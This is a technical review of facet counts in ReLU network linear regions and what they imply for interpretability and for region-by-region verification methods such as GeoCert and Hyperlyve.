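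The grid counts are the evidence for the binomial model, where p is each neuron's chance of contributing a facet. The paper reports that fitted binomial curves closely match the histograms. The low end of the distribution is a useful test of the model, but the skew is not, because a binomial distribution with small p has a longer right tail, as the counts from the full searches do. For 128 neurons and a mean of 3.10, the model predicts that about 18% of regions have no facet or only one, but every region of a generic network with these layer sizes has at least 2. A grid can still produce counts of 0 or 1 by missing neighbouring regions, so a good fit at the low end would suggest that the grid had missed some.

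The binomial model also predicts too wide a spread. With 128 neurons and a mean near 4, its variance is about 3.9, while a formula that Kabluchko quotes gives a variance of π²/2 − 4, or about 0.93, for the number of sides of the typical cell in a random line pattern. A binomial distribution is close to a Poisson distribution when n is large and p is small. *Cells with many facets in a Poisson hyperplane tessellation* (2016) mentions the Poisson distribution as a simple guess for the typical cell's facet count and derives how the probability of very high counts actually falls off.

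### Regions that contain training data

Gaines and Bi compared regions with and without training data in three networks, using 10,000 training points for each:

| Data | Inputs searched | Hidden layers searched | Performance on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 5 features | 8, 8, 8 | 90% accuracy |
| CIFAR-10 colour photographs | 10 features | 64, 64 | 64% accuracy |
| Californian house prices | 8 original inputs | 128 | R² = 0.65 |

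In all three, the regions containing data tended to have more than 2d facets, and more facets than the other regions. Gaines and Bi treat this as an effect of training and leave finding its cause to future work.

Sampling alone could explain the counts above 2d. In the random tessellation, a point placed without regard to the hyperplanes lies in a cell with an average of 17.6 facets for five inputs (the dimension of the MNIST features), 34.5 for eight (house prices) and 47.8 for ten (the CIFAR-10 features). These averages are 76%, 116% and 139% higher than those of the typical cell, which are 10, 16 and 20. Counts above 2d are therefore expected even if the data have no special relation to the folds. The predicted excess is large enough to account for the whole reported pattern, although the tessellation is too simple a model to show that sampling is the cause.

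The model probably exaggerates the effect for MNIST, because the searched layers have only 24 neurons, which limits each region to at most 24 facets. The house-price network is closer to the model because its 128 folds are flat, but neither its folds nor its data are spread evenly through space. A region's chance of containing a training point depends on how much of the data distribution it covers, and even a region of infinite volume can cover very little of it.

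In the two image networks, the layer that produces the features ends in a ReLU, so no feature can be negative. The coordinate hyperplanes divide the feature space into 32 parts with five features and 1,024 with ten, and all the data lie in just one of them. The search also covers the other parts, so the group of regions without data includes many that no image could reach. A fairer comparison would leave those out. For CIFAR-10 and house prices, the comparison regions also come from a search that stopped early and stayed near its starting point.

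### Bounded and unbounded regions

In the full searches with 16 neurons per layer, the share of bounded regions rose between one layer and four, from 77% to 94% for networks with two inputs and from 44% to 84% for networks with five.

In the three networks trained on real data, regions with more facets were more often unbounded, except that regions with exactly d facets were all unbounded, because a bounded region must have at least d + 1. The four-neuron network has the opposite pattern. Its two bounded regions have 3 and 4 facets, and its eight unbounded regions have 2.6 on average.

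In the two classification networks, unbounded regions made up a larger share of the regions with data than of all regions. In the house-price network, they made up a smaller share. Gaines and Bi suggest that a classifier needs most of its folds between the classes, where its decision boundaries lie, which leaves many data points in the outer regions. A network that predicts prices has to fit the data points themselves, so more of its folds lie among them. Size may also matter, since points far from most of the folds tend to be in unbounded regions.

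### Changes during training

Fan and colleagues tracked a network with five inputs and two hidden layers of 20 neurons over 400 epochs of training. The network used 388,878 patient records to predict whether someone with COVID-19 was at high risk. They found fewer regions as training progressed. Regions with fewer than 8 facets became rarer and those with 10 to 13 became more common, but none had more than 22. The paper describes 22 as about half the number of neurons and concludes that most regions remained simple, although 22 is above its threshold of 20.

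Changes in the biases could explain part of the shift. If the biases started near zero, as in the paper's other experiments, most of the regions found by sampling random points would have been close to cones. For one hidden layer, the limit on the mean facet count is 2d − 2 = 8 with zero biases and 2d = 10 otherwise. The surrounding box, from −5 to 5, can add as many as 10 walls to a region, and the number it adds may have changed as the folds moved.

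We can also learn little about the patients from the sample. All five inputs are yes-or-no answers coded as 1 or 0, so the records contain at most 32 different combinations. The 8,000 sample points came from a cube with coordinates between −1 and 1. The paper describes this cube as three-dimensional, although the network has five inputs. Only one thirty-second of the five-dimensional cube has all its coordinates between 0 and 1.

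For the MNIST classifier, Gaines and Bi repeated the full search after every epoch and located the same 10,000 training images each time. The images gradually came to lie in regions with more facets. This is better evidence for an effect of training than a single comparison at the end, because a constant sampling bias would not produce a rise. But it comes from one network, and the layer that produces the features was also learning, so the images moved through the searched space. The regions around them may also have gained facets simply because they grew.

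Separating the two effects requires a second set of inputs, made by shuffling each feature independently among the training examples. This preserves each feature's range but removes the relations between features. One would then count facets around the real and shuffled inputs, both before and after training. If the real inputs have higher counts and the difference grows during training, size-biased sampling of inputs with the same ranges is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Counts around real examples held out from training would show whether any remaining effect is specific to the training points or extends to similar data.

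A further check would be to compare regions of similar size. Gaines and Bi already have the volumes of the MNIST classifier's bounded regions, and *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) describes each region by its volume, elongation and number of boundaries. If regions with data still had more facets than equally large regions without data, size alone could not explain the difference.

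The house-price network would be a good place to start, because its mean facet count over all regions stays at 15.86 throughout training. Counting facets around 10,000 real and 10,000 shuffled inputs, before and after training, would take 5.12 million LPs, or about eleven minutes at 7,500 LPs a second.

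## What a facet count says about the function

On a region with k facets, a ReLU network amounts to a rule with k conditions and one linear formula. Suppose the four-neuron network's output is the output of its last neuron. On region 1101, the rule is that if x > 0, y > 0, x + y > 1/2 and x + y < 1, the output is x + y − 1/2. The facet count is the length of the rule, which doesn't determine how complicated the function is, because a simple function can have long rules and short rules can combine into a very complicated function.

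### Regions as rules

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBox, a method that uses these rules to explain classifiers' decisions. At the time, researchers often explained a network by training a simpler model to imitate it, or by perturbing an input and studying the responses. Neither approach guarantees that the explanation matches what the network computes. OpenBox multiplies out the layers for the input's activation pattern to get the exact linear classifier for the region. The features with the most influence in that classifier serve as the explanation.

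Chu and colleagues wanted explanations to be exact and consistent, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations. The algebra makes the explanations exact. They are also consistent within a region, where all inputs share one classifier, but two nearly identical inputs on opposite sides of a facet get different classifiers. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) found that in untrained networks the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary is inversely proportional to the number of neurons. The neighbourhood in which OpenBox guarantees an identical explanation therefore shrinks as networks grow.

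OpenBox bases its explanation on a region's linear formula. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) also uses the inequalities that define the region, and is aimed at control systems for autonomous vehicles such as ships. To explain why a network chose an action, the method takes these inequalities, adds the requirement that the chosen action scores higher than every other, and uses LPs to remove the redundant inequalities. The paper calls the result "minimally complete".

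The result is the shortest exact description of the part of the region where the network chooses the action, but it can be much longer than the shortest sufficient reason. Suppose the four-neuron network accepts an input when its output is positive. For the input (0.3, 0.4), which lies in region 1101, the method lists all four conditions. But x + y > 1/2 is enough, because ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) is never less than x + y. Crossing x = 0 or y = 0 while x + y stays above 1/2 changes the formula but not the decision. Crossing x + y = 1 changes neither the formula nor the decision.

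The paper's algorithm also answers "why not" questions. If the alternative action can be chosen somewhere in the same region, the answer is a comparison of the two actions' linear scores. Otherwise, the algorithm tries every activation pattern that differs in one neuron, then every pattern that differs in two, and so on, until it finds a region where the alternative can be chosen. The explanation is then the set of conditions on the neurons that differ.

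This search uses the input's activation pattern but not its position. For example, the input (−0.1, −3) lies in region 0000 and has output 0. The closest patterns with a positive output are 1001, where x > 1/2, and 0101, where y > 1/2. Both differ from 0000 in two neurons, so the algorithm can return either one, even though the input must move more than 3.5 to reach y > 1/2 and only slightly more than 0.6 to reach x > 1/2.

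The main practical problem is the length of the rules. An average region of the house-price network has about 16 conditions, each with eight coefficients and a constant, so its rule contains about 144 numbers, not counting the formula. A generic one-layer network with 784 inputs and 1,568 neurons needs about 1.2 million. The paper calls its explanations "arguably not very satisfying" and reports no tests with users. It suggests pruning weights so that each condition involves fewer inputs. Similarly, Chu and colleagues found that training networks with sparse and non-negative weights made their formulas rely on more meaningful features.

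Another suggestion in the 2026 paper is to list a region's corners, based on the incorrect claim that a D-dimensional polytope has at most 2ᴰ of them, however large the network is. A hexagon has six corners in two dimensions, where the bound would be four. A range for each input can't replace the corners either. In region 1100, x and y both range from 0 to 1/2, but the point (0.4, 0.4) is within both ranges and outside the region.

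### Few facets and simple functions

Fan and colleagues interpret low facet counts as an implicit bias, a tendency to arrive at simple solutions that nobody explicitly asked for. They point out that regions have far fewer facets than the number of neurons would allow, both before and after training. Researchers use such biases to explain why networks with far more parameters than training examples often do not overfit. Fan and colleagues also connect the low facet counts to the finding that networks favour slowly varying functions, arguing that a network with few and simple regions does not oscillate much.

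A function can oscillate many times even if its regions have few facets. In a network with one input, the regions are intervals, so none has more than 2 facets. Ten stacked copies of the four-neuron zigzag layer have 40 neurons and produce more than a million straight segments. By Fan and colleagues' criterion, a region of this network is simple if it has fewer than 20 facets, so every region is simple even though the function goes up and down half a million times.

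The criterion also depends heavily on the network's shape. In a generic one-layer network with 784 inputs and 784 neurons, every region has 784 facets, so no region is simple. With 4,000 neurons, the mean is below 1,568 facets, so the average region is under the threshold of 2,000 and counts as "simple". This happens because adding neurons raises the threshold faster than the facet count.

The more basic objection is that the mean facet count hardly varies between networks of the same size. With one hidden layer, it is identical for almost all weight settings, so it is the same for a trained network, a random one and one that has memorised noise. For deeper networks, no proof establishes the mean, but in the full searches by Gaines and Bi it came close to 2d as the networks grew.

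Two networks with one hidden layer can have the same complete list of facet counts and still compute very different functions, because the output weights do not affect the folds. Freezing the hidden layer and retraining the output weights on shuffled labels can produce a different function on the same regions. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 makes the function 1,000 times steeper and leaves every facet in place.

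Fan and colleagues accept that the effect does not depend on training, and they propose widening the term "implicit bias" to include constraints that come from the network's geometry. Such a constraint does exist, and it explains why depth does not produce ever more complicated regions. But it cannot explain generalisation, because a bias that does so has to favour some of the functions a network can represent over others, and almost all of those functions satisfy this constraint.

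The low-rank theorems are a partial exception, because their lower limit reflects the fact that the function's output does not change along some input directions. The rank of the weight matrix gives the same information without counting facets.

### Region counts as a measure of complexity

The number of regions has a similar weakness, because typical networks have far fewer regions than the exponential maximum. Hanin and Rolnick proved that the average number of regions along a straight line through an untrained network's input space grows only linearly with the number of neurons.

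A single neuron adds many regions along a line only if its pre-activation passes through zero many times. To do this, the pre-activation must either swing widely or make smaller swings that happen to be centred on zero. Random weights rarely produce either pattern, and gradient-based training seems to have trouble finding weights that do.

In their work on activation patterns, Hanin and Rolnick tested whether a network forms more regions when it has to memorise data. They trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons on handwritten digits and replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones, which the network can only memorise. The number of regions along lines through the data stayed near 96, the number of neurons, and rose only slightly with the share of random labels. They then trained the same kind of network to memorise random labels for random points in the plane. The number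 of regions started near the predicted 96²/2 = 4,608 and increased with the amount of memorisation, but never by more than a small constant factor.

A network that has learned to recognise digits and one that has memorised noise have roughly the same number of regions, though the small difference is in the expected direction. The mean number of facets can vary less than the number of regions.

### Differences that the mean leaves out

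Two networks with the same mean facet count can differ in how many regions they have where every neuron contributes a facet. Training could create or avoid such regions, so the tail of the distribution could show a bias that the mean cannot. Even so, a very simple function can have a region with many facets. For example, if n unit vectors aᵢ are spaced evenly around a circle, the sum of the terms ReLU(aᵢ·v − 1) is a bowl whose flat bottom is a polygon with n sides.

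Facet counts at data points describe the rules that a network applies in use, provided the comparison corrects for the fact that inputs tend to fall in large regions. It also helps to record which neurons supply the facets, because only those neurons can switch first when the input moves. In region 1100, for instance, the third neuron cannot switch until one of the others has.

A facet count doesn't include the distance from an input to each wall. For neuron i's hyperplane, this distance is the absolute value of the pre-activation divided by the length of the coefficient vector aᵢ. The nearest hyperplane always supplies a facet, because no other hyperplane lies between it and the input, so finding this facet takes one division per neuron and no LPs. From (0.2, 0.1), the wall y = 0 is 0.1 away, x + y = 1/2 is about 0.14 away and x = 0 is 0.2 away.

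The nearest wall is not always the one that matters. If the input crosses y = 0, the output remains 0. If it crosses x + y = 1/2, the output starts to rise. The difference lies in how much the function's slope changes at the crossing. Let gᵢ be the rate at which the network's output responds to neuron i's output. It is the sum, over all paths from neuron i to the output that pass only through neurons that are on, of the product of the weights along the path. When neuron i switches on, the gradient of the function changes by

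gᵢaᵢ.

The other neurons don't change state at the crossing, so they don't contribute to the change in gradient. In the four-neuron network, crossing x = 0 from left to right at y = 1 switches on the first neuron, which has gᵢ = 1 and aᵢ = (1, 0), so the gradient changes from (0, 1) to (1, 1).

The typical change in gradient at a wall depends on the width of the network. In a network with one hidden layer of n neurons and standard random weights, whose variance is 2 divided by the number of incoming connections, crossing a wall changes the gradient by about √(2/n) of its length. That is 12.5% for 128 neurons and 1.4% for 10,000. In a wider network the walls are closer together, but the gradient changes less at each one. A facet count gives equal weight to every wall, however much the slope changes there.

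### Facets that do not affect the output

Some facets have no effect on the output because gᵢ is zero. In the four-neuron network, the third neuron has weight zero in the second layer, so its three facets never affect the output. The four facets between regions 0000, 1000, 0100 and 1100 also have no effect, because the last neuron is off there, so no path leads from the first layer to the output.

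Removing these facets merges the regions into linear pieces. The four regions where the last neuron is off become one piece with output 0, and the other six merge in pairs. Two facets on the line x = 0 also join into one, as do two on y = 0. The 10 regions and 14 facets become 4 linear pieces and 5 facets, and the mean facet count falls from 2.8 per region to 2.5 per piece.

Small changes to the last neuron give different functions on the same regions:

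| Last neuron's pre-activation | Regions | Facets | Linear pieces | Facets between pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1/2 | 10 | 14 | 4 | 5 |
| 1/2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) | 10 | 14 | 5 | 7 |
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) + 0.1 ReLU(x + y − 1) − 1/2 | 10 | 14 | 7 | 10 |

In the second row, the neuron is on where it was previously off. The piece with output 0 now contains (1, −1) and (−1, 1) but not their midpoint, so it is not convex. Unlike a region, a linear piece therefore cannot always be described by a list of linear inequalities.

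For networks with one hidden layer, Stargalla and colleagues give an exact test for folds that vanish from the output. A fold can vanish if its neuron's output weight is zero or if several neurons share a hyperplane and their changes of slope cancel. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, which has no bend at x = 0. Their algorithm groups the neurons by hyperplane and checks whether the changes of slope in each group sum to zero. In a generic network no two neurons share a hyperplane, so every fold whose neuron has a nonzero output weight affects the output, and the regions and linear pieces coincide.

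Deeper networks can lose facets even when they are generic. In the third row's network, the four regions with output 0 still merge after any small change to the weights. But this example exaggerates the effect, because the network's last layer has only one neuron. If the last layer had 20 neurons, each off half the time and independently of the others, all of them would be off for about one input in a million. Hanin and Rolnick prove that for almost all weights, most activation regions have different gradients, and they give a fully switched-off layer as the typical exception. Facet counts of regions and of linear pieces should therefore be close in networks with wide layers, but they can differ by a large factor in networks with narrow layers.

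### The polytope lens

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposes groups of neighbouring regions as the basic unit for describing what a network has learned. Neighbouring regions differ in one neuron and usually apply similar linear formulas. Researchers usually study single neurons or directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, but the paper proposes regions because a direction's meaning can change with scale. When Black and colleagues enlarged the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar, keeping their direction fixed, the network classified the picture as a cheetah, which could not happen in a purely linear network.

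"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" argues that if regions carry meaning, a trained network should place more boundaries between things it has to tell apart. The paper tests this on InceptionV1, an image classifier, by treating the activations at a hidden layer as the input to the rest of the network. At one late layer, this space has 40,768 dimensions. For each pair of images, the paper counts the neurons in later layers whose on/off states differ and divides by the distance between the two activation vectors. The resulting boundary density is the number of boundaries between two points per unit of distance, whereas a facet count is the number of boundaries surrounding a single point.

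Pairs from the same class had a lower density than pairs from different classes. The difference was small but statistically very clear, and it grew towards the output. An untrained network did not show this pattern.

Dividing by distance may not fully correct for the greater distance between images of different classes. It does so only if the number of differing neurons is proportional to distance, which is not the case in wide random layers with zero biases. For two vectors of equal length, the density in the next layer is about 6% higher at an angle of 90° than at 60°, and in the layer after that it is about 4% lower. Training changes the angles between classes, so such effects could contribute to a small difference that is absent before training. Comparing pairs at equal distances and angles would show whether they do.

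The number of neurons that differ between two regions' activation patterns can also understate the number of walls between them. In the earlier network with one input, the interval from −2 to −1 and the half-line beyond 1 differ in one neuron but are three crossings apart. Gaines and Bi point out this problem in an earlier bound on prediction error, which uses the number of differing neurons between the regions of training and test inputs. They recommend using the length of the shortest path in the neighbour graph instead. For ℓ layers of at most m neurons, that length is less than (m + 1)^ℓ, whatever the input dimension, because the first layer cuts a straight line between the regions into at most m + 1 intervals, and each later layer cuts every existing interval into at most m + 1 pieces.

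Black and colleagues found other evidence that activation patterns carry meaning. When they grouped similar patterns from GPT-2 small, a language model, many groups had a recognisable theme, such as web address prefixes or terms for patients in medical trials. But directions they extracted from the same model with a standard method also had mostly consistent meanings, which suggests that some features keep their meaning across many regions.

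Their prediction about scaling held only in part. If boundaries mark where a direction changes meaning, the predicted class should change where boundaries are dense. As they shrank an activation vector, it passed through a dense shell of boundaries about halfway to the origin. As they enlarged it, the class often changed where boundaries were sparse. The formula for a single region can explain this, since the function is linear there and the predicted class can change without any neuron switching.

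Every ReLU network has polytopes, including one with random weights, so their existence doesn't show what a network has learned. This is an obvious objection to the whole approach. The paper's best answer is its comparison with an untrained network, because that ties the claim to a difference that appears only after training. Black and colleagues write that they are "not sure" the approach is worth the effort, and that it may add little if networks mostly represent features as directions. They also have no way to break a region's meaning down into separate features.

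### Smooth activations and attention

Facets exist for any network whose function is piecewise linear. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number such as 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, still has a fold where the pre-activation is zero. A leaky ReLU neuron passes signals on both sides of its fold, so facets that would have no effect on the output with ordinary ReLU usually have a weak one. Convolutions also keep the function piecewise linear. Max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several values, adds walls where a different value becomes the largest, and the neurons' on/off states do not record these walls.

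Many language models use smooth activations such as GELU, whose slope rises gradually from about 0 to about 1, mostly between z = −2 and z = 2. These networks are generally not exactly linear on any region, so they have no facets to count. One can still record the sign of each pre-activation, but the surfaces where signs change are curved in later layers, and the network's slope does not jump when an input crosses one. Gaines and Bi say that their results have no immediate implications for these networks. Black and colleagues suggest "soft" polytopes with blurred boundaries, an idea from earlier work, but leave the details open.

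Attention, the mechanism by which language models combine information from different words, multiplies values computed from the words by weights that also depend on the words. The output is therefore not a linear function of the input, even if every neuron keeps its on/off state. Holding the attention weights fixed makes this step linear, but the resulting regions describe the network only for those weights.

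Facets can be counted exactly for a single block of ReLU neurons inside a language model if the vector entering the block is treated as the input. Most language models first rescale that vector to a roughly standard length, by a factor that depends on everything the vector represents. Adding an unrelated feature can therefore move the vector across a facet, unless all the block's folds pass through the origin, which makes its regions cones. Rescaling also keeps the block's inputs close to a sphere or an ellipsoid. Some of a region's facets may lie entirely away from that surface, so even an exact count can include facets that no input to the model ever reaches.

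## Verifying a network by walking from region to region

A classifier is robust at an input v, for a radius r, if every input within distance r of v gets the same label as v. Trying random inputs near v can turn up a counterexample but can't rule one out, because there are infinitely many inputs. But only finitely many regions come within distance r of v, and the network is linear inside each one, so a solver can check each region for counterexamples.

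The exact method walks outward from v's region:

1. Run v through the network to find its region, and put that region in a queue.
2. Take a region from the queue and look for an input in it that lies within distance r of v and has a different label. If there is one, stop, because the network is not robust.
3. Otherwise, find the region's facets that come within distance r of v.
4. Cross each of these facets and add any new regions to the queue.
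5. Go back to step 2. If the queue is empty, the network is robust at v.

Step 2 solves one optimisation problem per rival class, maximising the rival's score minus the score of v's label. If distance means the largest change to any single coordinate, the inputs within distance r form a box and the problem is an LP. With Euclidean distance, they form a ball, and the problem is still convex and can be solved efficiently.

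Suppose the four-neuron network's output is that of its last neuron, and the network accepts an input when this output exceeds 1/4. It rejects (0.2, 0.1), where the output is 0. To check that it rejects everything within Euclidean distance 0.3 of this point, the search starts in region 1100, where the output is 0 throughout. All three of the region's facets are within 0.3 of the point, so the search crosses them into regions 1000, 0100 and 1101. The output is also 0 in the first two. In region 1101 it is x + y − 1/2, which exceeds 1/4 only beyond the line x + y = 3/4, 0.318 away from the point. The search also enters region 0000, where the output is again 0 and whose corner at the origin is 0.224 away. No other region comes within 0.3, so checking five of the ten regions completes the proof. With a radius of 0.32, the search would find a counterexample in region 1101, just past the point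 (0.425, 0.325).

If there is a counterexample within distance r of v, the walk will find one. The straight segment from v to the counterexample stays within distance r, so the search crosses every facet that the segment crosses. If the segment passes through a place where facets meet, shifting the counterexample slightly avoids the problem. Xu and colleagues prove that their version of the search is complete for any closed convex set of inputs.

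### Fewer tests in a small neighbourhood

Most neurons can't switch within a small radius, and the search can often discard them without solving an LP. A facet is part of its neuron's hyperplane, so it is at least as far from v as the hyperplane is. In region 1100, the line x + y = 1 is 0.49 from v, so a search with radius 0.3 can ignore the third neuron.

Xu and colleagues apply this idea to boxes. Before searching, they use LPs to find which neurons' hyperplanes cut through the box, and then try flipping only those neurons. The first layer doesn't need these LPs, because over a box of half-width r around v, a linear pre-activation differs from its value at v by at most r times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

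Their search also works layer by layer, walking through the first layer's regions and, inside each one, through the pieces the second layer cuts it into. In the example, four first-layer regions come within 0.3 of v, and the last neuron's fold cuts only one of them within that distance. The second layer's hyperplanes stay fixed inside a first-layer region, so the program computes their coefficients once per first-layer region instead of after every crossing.

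Xu and colleagues give 2ᵀ as the worst-case number of patterns to check in a network with one hidden layer when T hyperplanes cut through the box. This bound is far too high when T is much larger than the number of inputs. For example, 20 hyperplanes in five dimensions form at most 21,700 regions, each with at most 20 neighbours to check, whereas 2²⁰ is more than a million.

The same walk can prove other properties if the test in step 2 is changed. For example, to show that the output never falls as one input rises, the program checks that the input's coefficient is at least 0 in every region. If it is, the property holds for the whole box, because the network is continuous. The four-neuron network passes this test for x because the coefficient of x is 0 or 1 in every region.

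### Crossing the nearest facet first

Often the radius is not given in advance, and the aim is to find the distance to the nearest label change. Whenever Xu and colleagues find a label change closer than the best so far, they limit the search to that distance. The final answer is exact, but a breadth-first search may visit distant regions before it finds its first label change.

GeoCert, an algorithm by Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019) in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, avoids this by always crossing the nearest facet. It keeps the facets in a queue sorted by distance from v, together with the pieces of the decision boundary in the regions it has entered. When a piece of the decision boundary reaches the front of the queue, its distance is the answer. From (0.2, 0.1), the search proceeds as follows:

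| Distance from v | Front of the queue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | wall y = 0 | enter region 1000 |
| 0.141 | wall x + y = 1/2 | enter region 1101 |
| 0.200 | wall x = 0 | enter region 0100 |
| 0.224 | a wall ending at (0, 0) | enter region 0000 |
| 0.316 | a wall ending at (1/2, 0) | enter region 1001 |
| 0.318 | decision boundary x + y = 3/4 | stop |

This order works like a ball growing around v, and the search enters only the regions the ball touches before reaching a label change. Each distance in the table is a proven radius once it comes off the queue, so a search that runs out of time still provides a guarantee. The drawback is that computing the exact distance to each facet requires solving a separate optimisation problem.

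*Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz et al.) replaces these distances with distances to whole hyperplanes. Each hyperplane distance takes one division to compute, but it can be much shorter than the distance to the facet. For example, the point (0.2, 0.1) is 0.2 from the line x = 0, but 0.45 from region 1101's facet on that line, which starts at (0, 1/2). With a radius of 0.3, a search based on hyperplanes examines eight patterns in the example instead of five. The eight include 0001, which no input produces.

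The extra patterns can't invalidate a proof, because the search still covers every relevant region, but they can prevent the method from finding one. If a decision boundary's hyperplane comes within r of the input but its nearest point lies outside the region being checked, the method may be unable to determine whether a real counterexample exists, and it then returns "unknown".

### Counterexamples are cheaper than proofs

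Proving that a network is safe requires checking every region within the radius, though a search for violations can stop at the first counterexample. Xu and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. For two of the three safety properties they tested, the search identified every violating network in the first region it examined. For the third, it identified most of the violating networks after about 10,000 regions.

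They also tested a digit classifier with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 20 neurons on 50 images. When they let each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, change by up to 0.01, the network failed on 11 of the images. When they raised the limit to 0.05, many of the counterexamples were in the same region as the original image, but in other cases the search visited more than 10,000 regions before finding one.

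Searching this classifier's entire input space would be infeasible, because a generic first layer of 40 neurons with 784 inputs produces all 2⁴⁰ patterns, or about 1.1 trillion, and every region has at least 40 facets. The local searches were feasible because few folds cross a small box. But 14 neurons that can switch inside the box still allow up to 16,384 patterns, so a search can exceed 10,000 regions even when most of the network's 60 neurons are fixed.

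A region's facet count is the number of ways to cross into a neighboring region, but a local search uses only the facets within distance r of the input. Two regions with 40 facets each can therefore take very different amounts of work to verify, depending on how many of those facets are within that distance.

### What a complete walk costs

When the search covers the whole input space, every exit counts. The trained networks with four inputs and 16 neurons per layer, which Gaines and Bi searched completely, show how the work grows with depth:

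| Hidden layers | Regions | Mean facets | Shared facets | LP tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 7.32 | 9,216 | 40,272 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 7.72 | 163,000 | 1.35 million |
| 3 | 223,000 | 7.82 | 872,000 | 10.7 million |
| 4 | 624,000 | 7.85 | 2.45 million | 39.9 million |

The number of shared facets is half the total facet count. The plain search solves one LP per neuron in each region. At 7,500 LPs a second, the two-layer search takes about three minutes and the four-layer search takes about an hour and a half.

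If the mean facet count is at most 2d, the number of shared facets is at most d times the number of regions. For the two-layer network this limit is about 169,000, slightly above the actual number. The search needs 42,242 crossings to reach every region from the first one. The other 121,000 or so shared facets lead to regions it has already found, and checking each one takes little more work than looking up a pattern in a list.

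If every neuron contributed a facet to every region, the two-layer network would have about 676,000 shared facets instead of 163,000. The search would look up four times as many patterns but solve the same 1.35 million LPs. Low facet counts do reduce the computation in Clarkson's redundancy test, because its LPs then have about 8 inequalities instead of 32.

The 2d limit keeps the number of exits per region manageable, but it doesn't limit the number of regions, which matters far more. From one layer to four, the mean facet count rises by 7%, while the number of regions grows 248-fold and the number of LPs nearly a thousandfold.

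### How many crossings separate two regions

The diameter of the neighbour graph is the largest number of crossings on a shortest path between two regions. The earlier bound on shortest paths limits it to (m + 1)^ℓ − 1 for ℓ hidden layers of at most m neurons. Almost every line crosses every first-layer hyperplane, so the regions at its two ends differ in every first-layer neuron. Each crossing flips one neuron, so the diameter of a generic network is at least the number of first-layer neurons.

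With one hidden layer, the two bounds agree and the diameter equals the number of neurons. For two layers of 16 neurons each, the diameter is between 16 and 288. In the four-neuron network, with layers of three and one, the bounds are 3 and 7, and the diameter is 4, which is the distance between regions 0000 and 1111.

The diameter limits the number of rounds in a breadth-first search, but a small diameter doesn't make a proof short. In the two-layer network, no region is more than 288 crossings from the starting point, but the search still has to visit all 42,243 regions. Regions at the same number of crossings from the start can be processed at the same time, so a computer with enough processors needs at most 289 rounds. The upper bound also holds for a search restricted to a ball or box, because a straight segment between two points of a convex set stays inside it.

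The upper bound on distance is too large to be useful for deep networks. It is about 17.6 billion for the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons. Typical distances are probably much smaller, since Hanin and Rolnick found that the average number of regions along a line in an untrained network grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

### Hyperlyve: a parallel search for stability proofs

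*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses a parallel search to prove that a control system is stable, meaning that it returns to its resting state after a disturbance. The system's state x changes at a rate f(x), with the resting state at x = 0. A standard way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function V, which behaves like stored energy. It is zero at rest, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves.

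Hyperlyve trains a ReLU network to serve as V and then checks it region by region. Since V is linear on each region, its smallest value there is at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to show that V is positive. The slope of V is also constant on each region, so V falls wherever

∇V · f(x) < 0,

with a fixed vector ∇V. The function f may still be complicated, and Hyperlyve bounds it on smaller and smaller boxes until it has either proved the inequality or found a violation. Any violations go back into the training data, and the cycle repeats until none remain.

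The search crosses facets layer by layer, as in the work of Xu and colleagues. The pieces inside one first-layer region never overlap those inside another, so different processors can search different first-layer regions without sharing a list of visited regions. Hyperlyve also replaces the separate LPs for each neuron with a convex-hull program, QHull, which finds all of a region's facets and corners at once.

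Yarbrough and colleagues compared it with the two other programs they knew of that produce exact inequalities for every region, and stopped each run after an hour. RPM is Vincent and Schwager's program, and Relucent is by Gaines and Bi. The times are in seconds:

| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers | Regions | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Bunny | 3 | 3 × 16 | 31,168 | 97.2 | 71.5 | 5.2 |
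| ACAS Xu | 5 | 6 × 50 | 39,835 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 | 8.0 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 2 × 64 | 734 | 3.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| Rejoin | 8 | 2 × 256 | 6,370,164 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 940.2 |

The table covers only the regions inside a bounded set of inputs. Hyperlyve is up to about 150 times faster than Relucent, with the largest gap on ACAS Xu, but RPM is slightly faster than Hyperlyve on LunarLander, which has the fewest regions in the table. Testing each of Rejoin's 512 neurons in every region would take about 3.3 billion linear programs, or five days at 7,500 a second. Hyperlyve finished Rejoin in under 16 minutes on a 64-core processor.

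To estimate Hyperlyve's average running time, Yarbrough and colleagues start with QHull's worst-case running time for a region, which grows like the number of hyperplanes raised to the power d/2, rounded down. They replace the number of hyperplanes with 2d because an average region has at most that many facets. This probably underestimates the average time, because the average of a power is larger than the power of the average. With eight inputs the power is 4, so a region with 32 facets can take 16 times as long as one with 16 facets.

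For stability proofs, they compared Hyperlyve with α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, which took the top two places in a 2026 competition for neural network verifiers. Both ran on a graphics processor and had to handle V and f together over the whole domain. Hyperlyve verified a valid Lyapunov function for a two-jointed robot arm in 143 seconds, while neither of the others could do so within an hour. For models of an epidemic spreading among seven to ten connected groups, Hyperlyve took just over three seconds and the other two again ran out of time. On the Lorenz system, a three-dimensional model of convection, Vibecheck took 8.4 seconds and Hyperlyve took 11.7.

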